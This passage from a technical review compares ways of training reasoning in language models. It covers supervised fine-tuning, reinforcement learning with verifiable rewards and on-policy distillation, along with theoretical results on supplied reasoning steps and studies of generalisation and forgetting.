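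*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses on what it calls boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. If the success rate is 1%, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and training may settle on a common wrong approach before the model has sampled the right one. The paper's remedy protects solutions the base model already had but doesn't discover new ones, and the paper says the remedy can't replace distillation.

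Other researchers try to help the model find new reasoning paths. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past the base model's limits. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a second model writes the first few steps and the model in training has to finish the solution, so it still chooses most of its own steps. The unfamiliar opening leads it to paths it would rarely reach alone, and if it finishes correctly, the reward makes that kind of path more likely.

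## The case for a few supplied solutions followed by free practice

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, nearly every group of eight attempts will contain no correct ones, and GRPO gets no training signal from those groups. If training on written solutions first raises the success rate to 20%, about 83% of groups will include a success. This is a good argument for training on supplied solutions first, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and then using reinforcement learning with checked answers to make it succeed reliably.

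The order matters because SFT can introduce a step the model would almost never write, while reinforcement learning learns only from tokens the model has sampled. For instance, after training on a few worked parity problems, a model might occasionally write the running state, and an outcome reward would then reinforce the habit.

DeepSeek-R1's recipe alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. Several groups have since blended the two in a single stage and reported better results than with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of these comparisons were unfair. A bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training library, had made SFT use only the first part of each batch under a common memory-saving setting. A second bug gave some examples too much weight. Fixing both raised the average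 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%. The blended methods ran on other software, so the DeepSpeed bug had weakened only the SFT-then-RL results they were compared against.

Limozin and colleagues then trained two models on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
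|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best of five blended methods | 53.2% | 21.5% |

Llama, whose pretraining included little mathematics, benefited most from a separate first stage of SFT. About 60% of its attempts were already correct when reinforcement learning began. The two blended methods that Limozin and colleagues reran never got above 30% on Llama in 500 steps. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning alone, so their experiment shows that two stages worked better than a blend, but not how much SFT adds.

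### Learning from weak rewards

The first stage should matter even more when the rewards are poor. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested three such conditions: very few problems, partly wrong answer keys and no answer keys. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so that GRPO had both correct and incorrect attempts to learn from.

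Qwen learned a surprising amount from eight problems. The table shows when each model's training reward first reached 99% of its maximum and how many percentage points the model had gained by then.

| Model | Eight problems in | Step | MATH-500 | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
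| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Science | 268 | +25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Science | 161 | +32.3 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Science | 61 | +7.3 | +1.8 |

At the same training steps, models trained on 2,048 problems mostly scored within about two points of these results. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a slow rise in reward means the model is learning methods that transfer, while a fast rise means it is memorising the eight answers. The contrast between Qwen and Llama fits this conclusion well. The two Qwen models fit it less well, since the one that peaked sooner gained more on MATH-500. Unlike the Qwen models, the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, so Qwen may have had more easy gains left, such as learning the answer format.

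For the second condition, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated 30% wrong answers. In mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains even at 70%, but Llama got worse from 50%. Qwen also got worse from 50% on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama was memorising the answers.

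With no answer key, the reward has to come from the model's own output. Rewarding confidence made performance collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer helped only the Qwen models that specialise in mathematics. In one failure, a model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because 0 was the majority answer.

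Rahman and colleagues suspected that Llama was reaching correct answers without sound reasoning. They had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the written steps supported the answer, and on mathematics Llama's did so much less often than Qwen's. They call this property faithfulness, but it concerns only the logic of the text. (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether supplied traces make the steps matter more to the answer, which a later section covers.)

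They then tried to prepare a base version of Llama 3.2 3B for reinforcement learning. Some copies were first pretrained further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Every copy then went through SFT on the same 43,500 problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions. The table shows how much each copy improved on mathematics and science tests in the reinforcement learning that followed.

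| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Reasoning traces | Modest | None to speak of | Modest |
| Continued pretraining, final solutions | Little or none | Modest | Little or none |
| Continued pretraining, reasoning traces | Largest | Largest | Largest |

Continued pretraining strengthened the effect of the traces but couldn't replace them. In the example Rahman and colleagues print, the "final solution" is a worked solution in five steps, so it was apparently the longer exploration before it that helped. Traces also made the steps support the answers more often, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

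The standard Instruct version of Llama, included for comparison, did not improve under any of the three conditions. This is odd because the same model had gained 10.8 points from eight problems in the earlier experiment, which had a shorter response limit. The repair experiment also covers only one small model and only mathematical training. Rahman and colleagues call SFT on traces "necessary", but Qwen learned without it, so the claim can hold only for models like this one.

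### Rewarding similarity to an expert's steps

Supplied solutions can also enter through the reward. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a project led from Google, designed such a method for problems that the model almost never solves. They used DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the s1 problems, which come in numbered steps. The model reads the problem and the expert's first few steps, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. A program compares this step with the expert's and gives the reward

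R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the text that they share. To find M, the program takes the longest matching stretch and then looks for more matches on either side of it. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The reasoning before each step gets no grade, so it remains free-form.

Because rewards vary with how closely an attempt resembles the expert's solution, GRPO can learn from a group in which every attempt is wrong. But resemblance is a crude measure of quality. If the expert writes "x = 2", then "x = 3" shares four of its five characters and earns a reward of 0.8, while a correct step in different words may earn much less.

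Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on about 1,000 problems and averaged its results on four mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on full reasoning traces | 16.6% |
| SFT on final solutions | 16.3% |
| RLVR | 24.5% |
| SFT on final solutions, then RLVR | 17.4% |
| Step similarity | 27.6% |
| Step similarity, then RLVR | 28.3% |

The gains are small, and two of the tests have only 30 problems. The gains also depend on filtering out groups of attempts with nearly equal rewards. Without that filter, step similarity scored 24.7%. Rewarding the similarity of the whole solution gave 25.9%, so dividing it into steps seems to help.

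In software engineering tasks, the model has to match the expert's commands rather than the steps of a solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, the method raised a 7B coding model's score from 3.2% to 8.6%. The same model scored 4.2% after supervised fine-tuning on agents' work, though that training used different data.

Differences in the training data may explain why the 17.4% for SFT followed by RLVR seems to contradict Limozin and colleagues. Limozin and colleagues used 46 times as many problems as Deng and colleagues, and Muennighoff and colleagues had chosen the s1 problems partly because a Qwen model of this size failed on them. In their first stage, Deng and colleagues also trained on final solutions without the reasoning, which hardly helped Llama either. They report no run of RLVR after SFT on full traces, and Limozin and colleagues did not test step similarity,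 so it is still unclear which method is better.

These results count against supplying only a few solutions. About 1,000 traces greatly helped a 32B model in the s1 experiments but hurt this 7B model. The small models that benefited from a first stage were trained on tens of thousands of traces.

### A teacher for the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's score for each token that the student writes is the difference between two log probabilities:

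A_t = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 60%. If the teacher gives it 6%, given the same preceding text, the score is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is about +0.4. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence from teacher to student, which measures how much their predictions differ on text the student generated.

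In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compared on-policy distillation to having a chess coach grade each of your moves. It likened reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and hearing only who won, and SFT to watching a grandmaster play from positions you will rarely reach. In one example, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that the ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that start this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows from the text before it.

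The Qwen3 Technical Report compares two ways of improving a model that had already trained on a teacher's solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with a tenth of the computing time (presumably not counting the teacher's own training). Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to raise a different Qwen3 model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, after SFT on 400,000 examples. The lab also started with SFT because on-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, works only on what the student already writes.

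Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in practice in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 1.5B student on feedback from a teacher that was the same model after reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But when they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at the problems that only the trained student had solved, there were none left that only the trained student could validly solve. At least on this test, distillation made problems the student could already solve much easier for it, but didn't enable it to solve new ones.

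With another pair of models, training collapsed. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher almost never produced such responses. The teacher had given high scores to the few long, repetitive responses that the student produced at the start, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. Ignoring responses that hit the limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT avoided the collapse and gave 16.4% accuracy, though that student was also stronger to begin with.

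In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) made that SFT version by training the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. They also found that one 1.5B student closed more than 80% of the gap to a teacher of its own size but learned nothing from a 7B teacher with slightly higher scores. For the student to learn, its most likely tokens have to overlap with the teacher's, and SFT on the teacher's responses increases that overlap.

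The teacher's advice also gets worse as the student's text gets longer. When the teacher took over a student's attempt after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. This is a serious weakness for long reasoning, where a student needs the most help.

### Does the teacher narrow the search?

Learning one approach from a supplied solution may make a model less likely to use others. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation is prone to this because its loss penalises a student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for dropping some of the teacher's approaches. In the successful case from Cui and colleagues, the student could solve 73 of the 90 AIME problems before training and only 65 after, though part of that drop is due to the student having had more attempts before training.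 Yue and colleagues found that RLVR can also narrow the range of solutions a model explores, so supplied solutions are not the only possible cause.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence that a student takes on its teacher's habits. They took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. It fell to about the same level with a 7B teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student did at the start.

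Copying a teacher's habits can also be useful. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training a student to reason as briefly as its teacher without hurting the student's performance. Thinking Machines Lab found that training Qwen3-8B on company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, and that distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%.

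Later practice can undo some of what a model has copied. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, Qwen picked up DeepSeek-R1's wordiness during SFT and wrote about 5,000 tokens per response. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 3,700 while accuracy rose. But reinforcement learning can't easily restore an approach that SFT has made very rare, so some of the methods in Yu and colleagues' survey weaken the imitation and try to keep alternative tokens likely enough for the model to sample later.

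However, variety is not worth preserving for its own sake. In Rahman and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama learned less. The models that improved most had the widest range of paths whose steps supported the answer.

A high score after SFT also doesn't guarantee a good starting point for RLVR. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared five ways to prepare a model for RLVR. Mixing reasoning traces with material that had none gave the lowest accuracy before RLVR and the highest after it, on both AIME tests and on GPQA Diamond. Training on the traces last gave better scores before RLVR, but partly overwrote what the model had learned from the other material. Trainers who keep the model with the best score after SFT may therefore discard the one that would improve most with RLVR.

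## What supplied steps add to what answers alone can teach

Supplied steps might help a model by giving it information about the right method that the answers lack, or by making it easier to find a method that the answers already determine. Theorists can study these two effects separately on small artificial problems.

### Answers that determine the method but don't teach it

The standard example is a harder version of parity. The learner receives d bits and has to predict whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, but it isn't given the positions. If 16 of 32 positions count, there are about 601 million possible subsets.

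A few dozen answers normally contain all the information needed to identify the right subset. Each answer gives an equation about whether a sum is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, can find the subset from roughly d of these equations in about d³ operations.

Gradient descent gets almost nothing from the same answers because it depends on partial success. A guess with 15 of the 16 positions right gives the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a guess with every position wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the gradient therefore hardly depends on which subset is the right one. Its variance over the possible subsets is at most

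F² / N

where N is the number of subsets and F² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output. With 601 million subsets, the part of the gradient that could point to the right one is typically no more than 1/24,500 of F. With 32 positions out of 64, it is less than a billionth. Small errors in the gradient can easily hide a signal that weak. Lack of depth isn't the obstacle here, since the bound also covers models that could compute the answer perfectly well with the right parameters.

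*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) adds intermediate results to the training examples as labels. The first label is the parity of the first two positions that count, the second is the parity of the next two, and so on. Further labels combine neighbouring pairs until only the answer is left. For 16 such positions, this makes 15 labels, including the answer. Each label depends on two earlier values, so the learner has to find one pair at a time, out of 496 for the first label and 1,035 for the last, rather than the whole subset at once.

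They proved that the number of updates a simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, needs to learn the task grows only polynomially with d when it has these labels, but exponentially when it doesn't. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the labels, but learned nothing in more than two million steps without them.

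Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single update if it is given the correct earlier results while it learns to predict the next one. It needs slightly more than d² examples, up to a constant factor. In their experiments with 64-bit inputs and 32 relevant positions, a model that produced 31 values in sequence but got feedback only on the last learned nothing. A second model, which got feedback on all 31 but had to work from its own earlier values, also never learned to give the right answer. Training succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct earlier values, or when they blocked later steps until the earlier ones were informative. Training on a teacher's partial solutions causes exposure bias, but here it also made the later steps learnable.

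These proofs assume that the inputs are uniformly random, that the number of relevant positions grows with d, and that the gradient contains small worst-case errors. They also assume that the learner receives only averaged gradients, so it can't combine individual examples as Gaussian elimination does. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result covers full gradient descent but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parities from specially chosen starting parameters. Kim and Suzuki built the parity of two values into their transformer, so it only had to learn which positions to attend to.

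The comparison with answer-only training also requires on the order of d¹¹ examples, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits, and even then the proven gap is only polynomial. The proof gives an exponential gap only with exponentially many examples. For ordinary amounts of data, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

Stronger results exist for other problems. Wies and colleagues proved that a network can efficiently learn any function computable in polynomial time if its training examples include the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone.

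Noise can have a similar effect, because Gaussian elimination fails when some of the answers are wrong. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a simple rule that picks each new bit at random, with probabilities that depend on the last d bits. An efficient algorithm can learn to predict the final bit from full paths, but none can do so from final bits alone if noisy parity is as hard as most cryptographers assume.

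### How many examples the steps save

So far the benefit has been in computation. To measure the information in the steps, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, ask how easily a learner can tell the right rule from a wrong one. For two rules h₁ and h₂ that each produce steps and an answer, they define

I(h₁, h₂) = −log P(same steps and same answer)

where the probability is over random inputs. The CoT information at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest such value between the true rule and any rule that gives a different answer on more than a share ε of inputs. It measures how well the most deceptive bad rule can hide. With N candidate rules, a learner that picks any rule consistent with all the examples will have an error of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, after

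(log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and the learner wants an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The numerator is 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9. If the examples contain only answers, a bad rule can match the true one on almost 99% of inputs. If they also contain steps, the same rule may conflict with the examples much more often.

| Inputs on which the most deceptive bad rule matches | CoT information | Examples needed |
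|---|---|---|
| 99% (answers only, or uninformative steps) | 0.010 | 986 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 15 |

In the second row, one example with steps teaches as much as about 22 with answers alone. Steps unrelated to the answer don't reduce the number of examples needed, while a step that states the whole rule reduces it to one. Altabaa and colleagues also prove that with fewer than log(1/δ) / I(ε) examples, there is a chance of at least δ that some bad rule still fits everything the learner has seen.

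In simulations, supplying the steps reduced the number of examples needed much more in some tasks than in others. One task was to learn a small machine that reads ten symbols, changes state after each and then accepts or rejects the string. The predicted reduction from supplying the states was a factor of about 600, and the measured reduction was between 100 and 1,000. Most of the information came from the earlier states. Another task was to learn a rule that produces each new bit from a weighted sum of the last eight. The predicted factor there was 6, and the measured factor was about 5.

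For hidden parity, the CoT information is the same with and without the steps. Two subsets that differ in a single position give the same answer on half of all inputs, and whenever they do, their intermediate labels also match. I(ε) is therefore log 2, or 0.693, in both cases. For 16 positions out of 32, the formula gives 34 examples at 95% confidence. Steps may still save some examples in practice, since they would rule out most wrong subsets sooner, but the large advantage in the experiments must come from easier computation.

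The benefit of supplied steps can also depend on the length of the reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) studies learners that have to discover one fixed next-token rule, which produces the answer after T steps. If the examples include every step, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. With answers alone, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to T or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules. The result assumes a deterministic rule from a family of limited complexity.

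When the rule picks tokens at random, Doron-Arad and colleagues found that learning from answers alone requires at most about T/ε times as many examples as learning from full paths, allowing a constant-factor difference in accuracy. For some families of rules, the factor is that large. For their rule that looks back d bits, with T = d², learning takes about d²/ε examples from answers alone and about d/ε from full paths, ignoring logarithmic factors.

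All of these savings assume that some rule available to the learner produces both the supplied steps and the answers. Under that assumption, steps can never reduce the information per example. Altabaa and colleagues warn that steps can do harm when the assumption fails. If a learner can reproduce the answers but not the teacher's steps, every rule available to it may fit the steps equally badly. Training to match the steps then gives no guarantee about the answers, and the learner would do better to ignore the steps.

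### Supplying steps and grading them

A learner that already has complete attempts to study may not need a grade for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two datasets of attempts. One has a reward for each step and the other only the total. With only the totals, they estimate a reward for each step, choosing the estimates so that they add up as closely as possible to the known total for each attempt. They then use these estimates to predict how well a new policy, meaning a way of choosing steps, would do. The error in that prediction is at most on the order of

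H^(3/2) · √(C log(N/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts and N the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the dataset includes that step there.

By this bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. That is a large increase, but many researchers had expected exponential growth. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the paths in the dataset were generated by choosing at random, and the new policy always chooses correctly. The new policy is then about a million times as likely to produce the correct path as random choice is. But if the situation at each step depends only on the number of steps taken so far, C is only 2.

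With good coverage, total rewards are enough because different attempts pass through the same situations. Errors in the estimated rewards for the beginning and end of one attempt may cancel, but they will show up when the same beginning leads to a different end.

This doesn't contradict the parity results, because the missing information is different. In the parity experiments, the answer-only learner never saw a correct path. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the learner sees every step of every attempt and lacks only grades for the steps. Good coverage also means that the dataset includes the right steps reasonably often, whereas a model that guessed the 15 parity labels at random would get them all right only once in 32,768 attempts. The theorem also concerns how many examples a learner needs, not how much computation, and hidden parity takes few examples to learn from answers alone.

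Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the positive result to learners that collect their own attempts, again under a coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem without coverage in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters if the learner sees only the total reward. If it sees a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows roughly as the square of the number of parameters.

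Coverage is a serious problem for language models. A model picks each token based on the entire text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to that text, so once two attempts differ, their texts never match again. In discussing a method that trains on preferences between responses, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole paths. The theorem is therefore little reassurance for a model that rarely writes good paths.

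Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which estimate the chance of success after a step. Using that chance as the reward can lead to a worse policy, because a model can collect the reward repeatedly by staying in promising positions. Rewarding the change in that chance leads to the best policy, because the changes add up to the total improvement.

Reinforcement learning can work without a grade or a demonstration for every problem. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple transformer to follow paths through a graph, rewarding only the final answer. They proved that it learns to move one point at a time and can then follow longer paths than those in training. This works only if enough of the training problems are short, and learning becomes infeasible as their share approaches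 zero.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a model trained first on a mixture of short and long demonstrations of parity, and then with rewards. In a simplified version of this setup, the model provably learns the task efficiently as long as the share of long demonstrations isn't exponentially small in the number of bits.

### When more steps make long reasoning worse

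A model may have to continue for more steps than its training examples contain. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, worked out when a small attention model succeeds at this.

Each training task is to find D unknown weights from L noisy examples, which the model sees as context. The supplied path is K steps of gradient descent on those examples, starting with every weight at zero. The model learns to predict the next estimate of the weights from the context and the current estimate. On a new task, it repeats this prediction for as many steps as desired.

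With M training tasks, the training budget is

φ = (M / D) × (K − 1)

or tasks per dimension times K − 1. The first step doesn't count because the model's trainable matrix multiplies the current estimate, which is still zero. Each later step gives D equations for the D² entries of the matrix, so with enough context the model can learn the exact rule once φ exceeds 1. For D = 100, 150 tasks with two steps each and 30 tasks with six steps each both give φ = 1.5.

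The other important quantity is the context length per dimension, α = L / D. When α is below 1, the context has fewer examples than unknown weights. The table shows what happens to the squared error when the model runs for a very long time. The boundaries φ₋ and φ₊ depend on α.

| Context | Training budget | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Any length | φ above both 1 and 1/α | Exact recovery: the model matches gradient descent |
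| α below 1 | φ between φ₊ and 1/α | The error stays bounded |
| α below 1 | φ between φ₋ and φ₊ | The error grows exponentially |
| α below 1, or α above 1 | φ below φ₋, or φ below 1 | The error grows with the square of the number of steps |

Quadratic growth occurs when, in some directions, the model adds the same error at every step and never corrects it. After 50 steps, the estimate has moved by 50 times that amount. Growth becomes exponential when each step also multiplies the existing estimate. With a multiplier of 1.1, the total after 50 steps is about 1,164 times the amount added per step.

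With short contexts, a model can therefore get worse before it gets better as the budget of supplied steps grows. With a small budget, it mostly ignores its current estimate and keeps adding nearly the same thing. With a larger budget, it starts to use the estimate, but by a wrong rule that magnifies errors. It learns the right rule only with still more supplied steps. At α = 0.5, exact recovery requires φ above 2, twice as much as with a long context.

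Takanami and Pehlevan derived these results for a model with most of its parameters fixed, in the limit of very large D. They then trained all the parameters of two small attention models. Both kept working beyond the length of their training paths when the budget was large enough, and both did worst at intermediate budgets. The model with softmax attention, which standard transformers use, showed no clear boundary between the two types of growth.

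They suggest that the same mechanism might explain a finding by Ren and colleagues (2026), whose language models got worse and then recovered during SFT on long reasoning traces. The connection is loose, because Ren and colleagues followed models during training, whereas the theory compares fully trained models that had different amounts of data.

### From toy models to language models

The learners in the parity proofs start with no knowledge of the task. A pretrained language model has been trained on many worked calculations and may already sometimes write useful steps, which is why R1-Zero could improve from rewards for correct answers. The hardness results are most relevant to methods that a model would almost never produce without help.

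The supplied steps in these theorems are also correct and always have the same form. Real solutions vary in wording and often contain mistakes, and a small student may be unable to reproduce a strong teacher's reasoning. The warning from Altabaa and colleagues then applies, and the problem it describes may partly explain why SFT on about 1,000 long traces lowered a 7B model's average score in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. This would be hard to check because computing CoT information means comparing candidate rules one by one, which is feasible for the 6,561 rules in the weighted-sum simulation but not for a network with billions of parameters.

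Unlike a language model, the model that Takanami and Pehlevan studied also sees only its latest estimate, so it can't go back to an earlier step and notice a mistake. Their thresholds are therefore no guide to how many traces a language model needs. Their point about redundancy, that a supplied step helps only if it rules out something the other steps left open, is more likely to apply to language models. Hwang and colleagues found that students did no worse when part of the middle of each trace was removed, which is at least consistent with this.

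## Which training carries over to new kinds of problem

A model that trains on mathematics may also get better at science and programming, or it may get worse at things it could already do. Researchers therefore measure out-of-domain accuracy, which is accuracy on kinds of problem that were not in the training, and forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities. In 2025, a common view was that reinforcement learning led to higher out-of-domain accuracy and less forgetting, while SFT mostly taught models to repeat what they had seen. Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the difference came from how researchers had set up the SFT.

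### Card games and street directions

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which reads both text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. In the first, the model combined the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model followed route instructions through city streets, choosing compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

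| Task under the changed rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation scores are the share of individual moves that were correct. A failure to learn something general does not fully explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%, since guessing among a handful of turns would score higher. The model was probably still answering in compass directions. If so, it had memorised the form of the answer, which is weaker evidence about whether SFT can teach a way of reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that this SFT did not use long reasoning traces.

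The reinforcement learning started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the output format. A checking program gave feedback on each attempt, and the model could then revise its answer. Allowing more revisions improved generalisation.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same pattern in more realistic training. They compared over 20 open reasoning models and found that the type of fine-tuning predicted how well gains in mathematics carried over, more consistently than model size or architecture did. Because public models differ in many ways at once, they also ran a controlled test, training one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model and another on the same mathematics questions with GRPO,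 rewarding only correct answers. The table gives averages over four tests in each group.

| Tests | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The 51.0% is the mean of the four scores that Huan and colleagues report. Their printed average, 60.0%, doesn't match them.)

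SFT carried over to other kinds of reasoning fairly well, with a gain of 15 points. But on HaluEval (last row), where the model must judge whether a text contains made-up information, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after SFT. Guessing between yes and no should be right about half the time, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the form the scoring program required. This would still matter to a user, but it is a different problem from losing the knowledge.

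Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changed each model. On mathematics questions, their measure of the shift in the model's internal states was 19.2 after SFT and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. But on the non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the shifts were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9. Next-token probabilities fit the explanation better, because SFT changed them much more than reinforcement learning did on both kinds of task.

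### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model can usually succeed at a new task in several ways, some of which require changing the model more than others. Suppose it already solves the task by method A in 10% of its attempts and by method B in 1%. To succeed every time while keeping the two methods in proportion, it has to make each about nine times as likely. If it instead trains on supplied solutions that all use method B, B has to become a hundred times as likely and A has to disappear. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it strengthens solutions that the model has sampled.

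*RL's Razor* (2025) connects this tendency to forgetting. It found that how much a model forgets old abilities depends on how far its predictions on the new task have moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, and not on the training algorithm itself. According to Lambert, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across several types of SFT and reinforcement learning, which is surprising because it is measured without using any of the old tasks.

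The relationship between distance and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). The paper also found that GRPO moved models less and made them forget less than SFT did, but the correlation was only 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. It describes the earlier evidence as coming mostly from synthetic tasks. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a larger shift disrupts old knowledge and whether the rule holds for the largest models.

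If distance is what matters, trainers can limit it without giving up SFT. Yu and colleagues describe methods that add a KL divergence penalty to the SFT loss or ignore updates that go too far. The source of the solutions also matters. *Retaining by Doing* found that SFT caused less forgetting when the solutions came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Scores that fall before they rise

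Ren and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base model on 20,480 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B, all with correct answers and each up to 16,384 tokens long. After one pass over the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of much better mathematics, slightly better science and worse instruction following. They then trained for eight passes, or 640 updates. The table shows averages over three runs.

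| Test | Before | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per science question | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

The last row helps explain the dip. After 20 updates, the model was writing 23 times as much per science question as before, and it averaged 28,300 tokens on the instruction-following test, where the limit was 32,768. It had learned to write longer responses before it learned when to stop, so many responses must have reached the limit before giving an answer.

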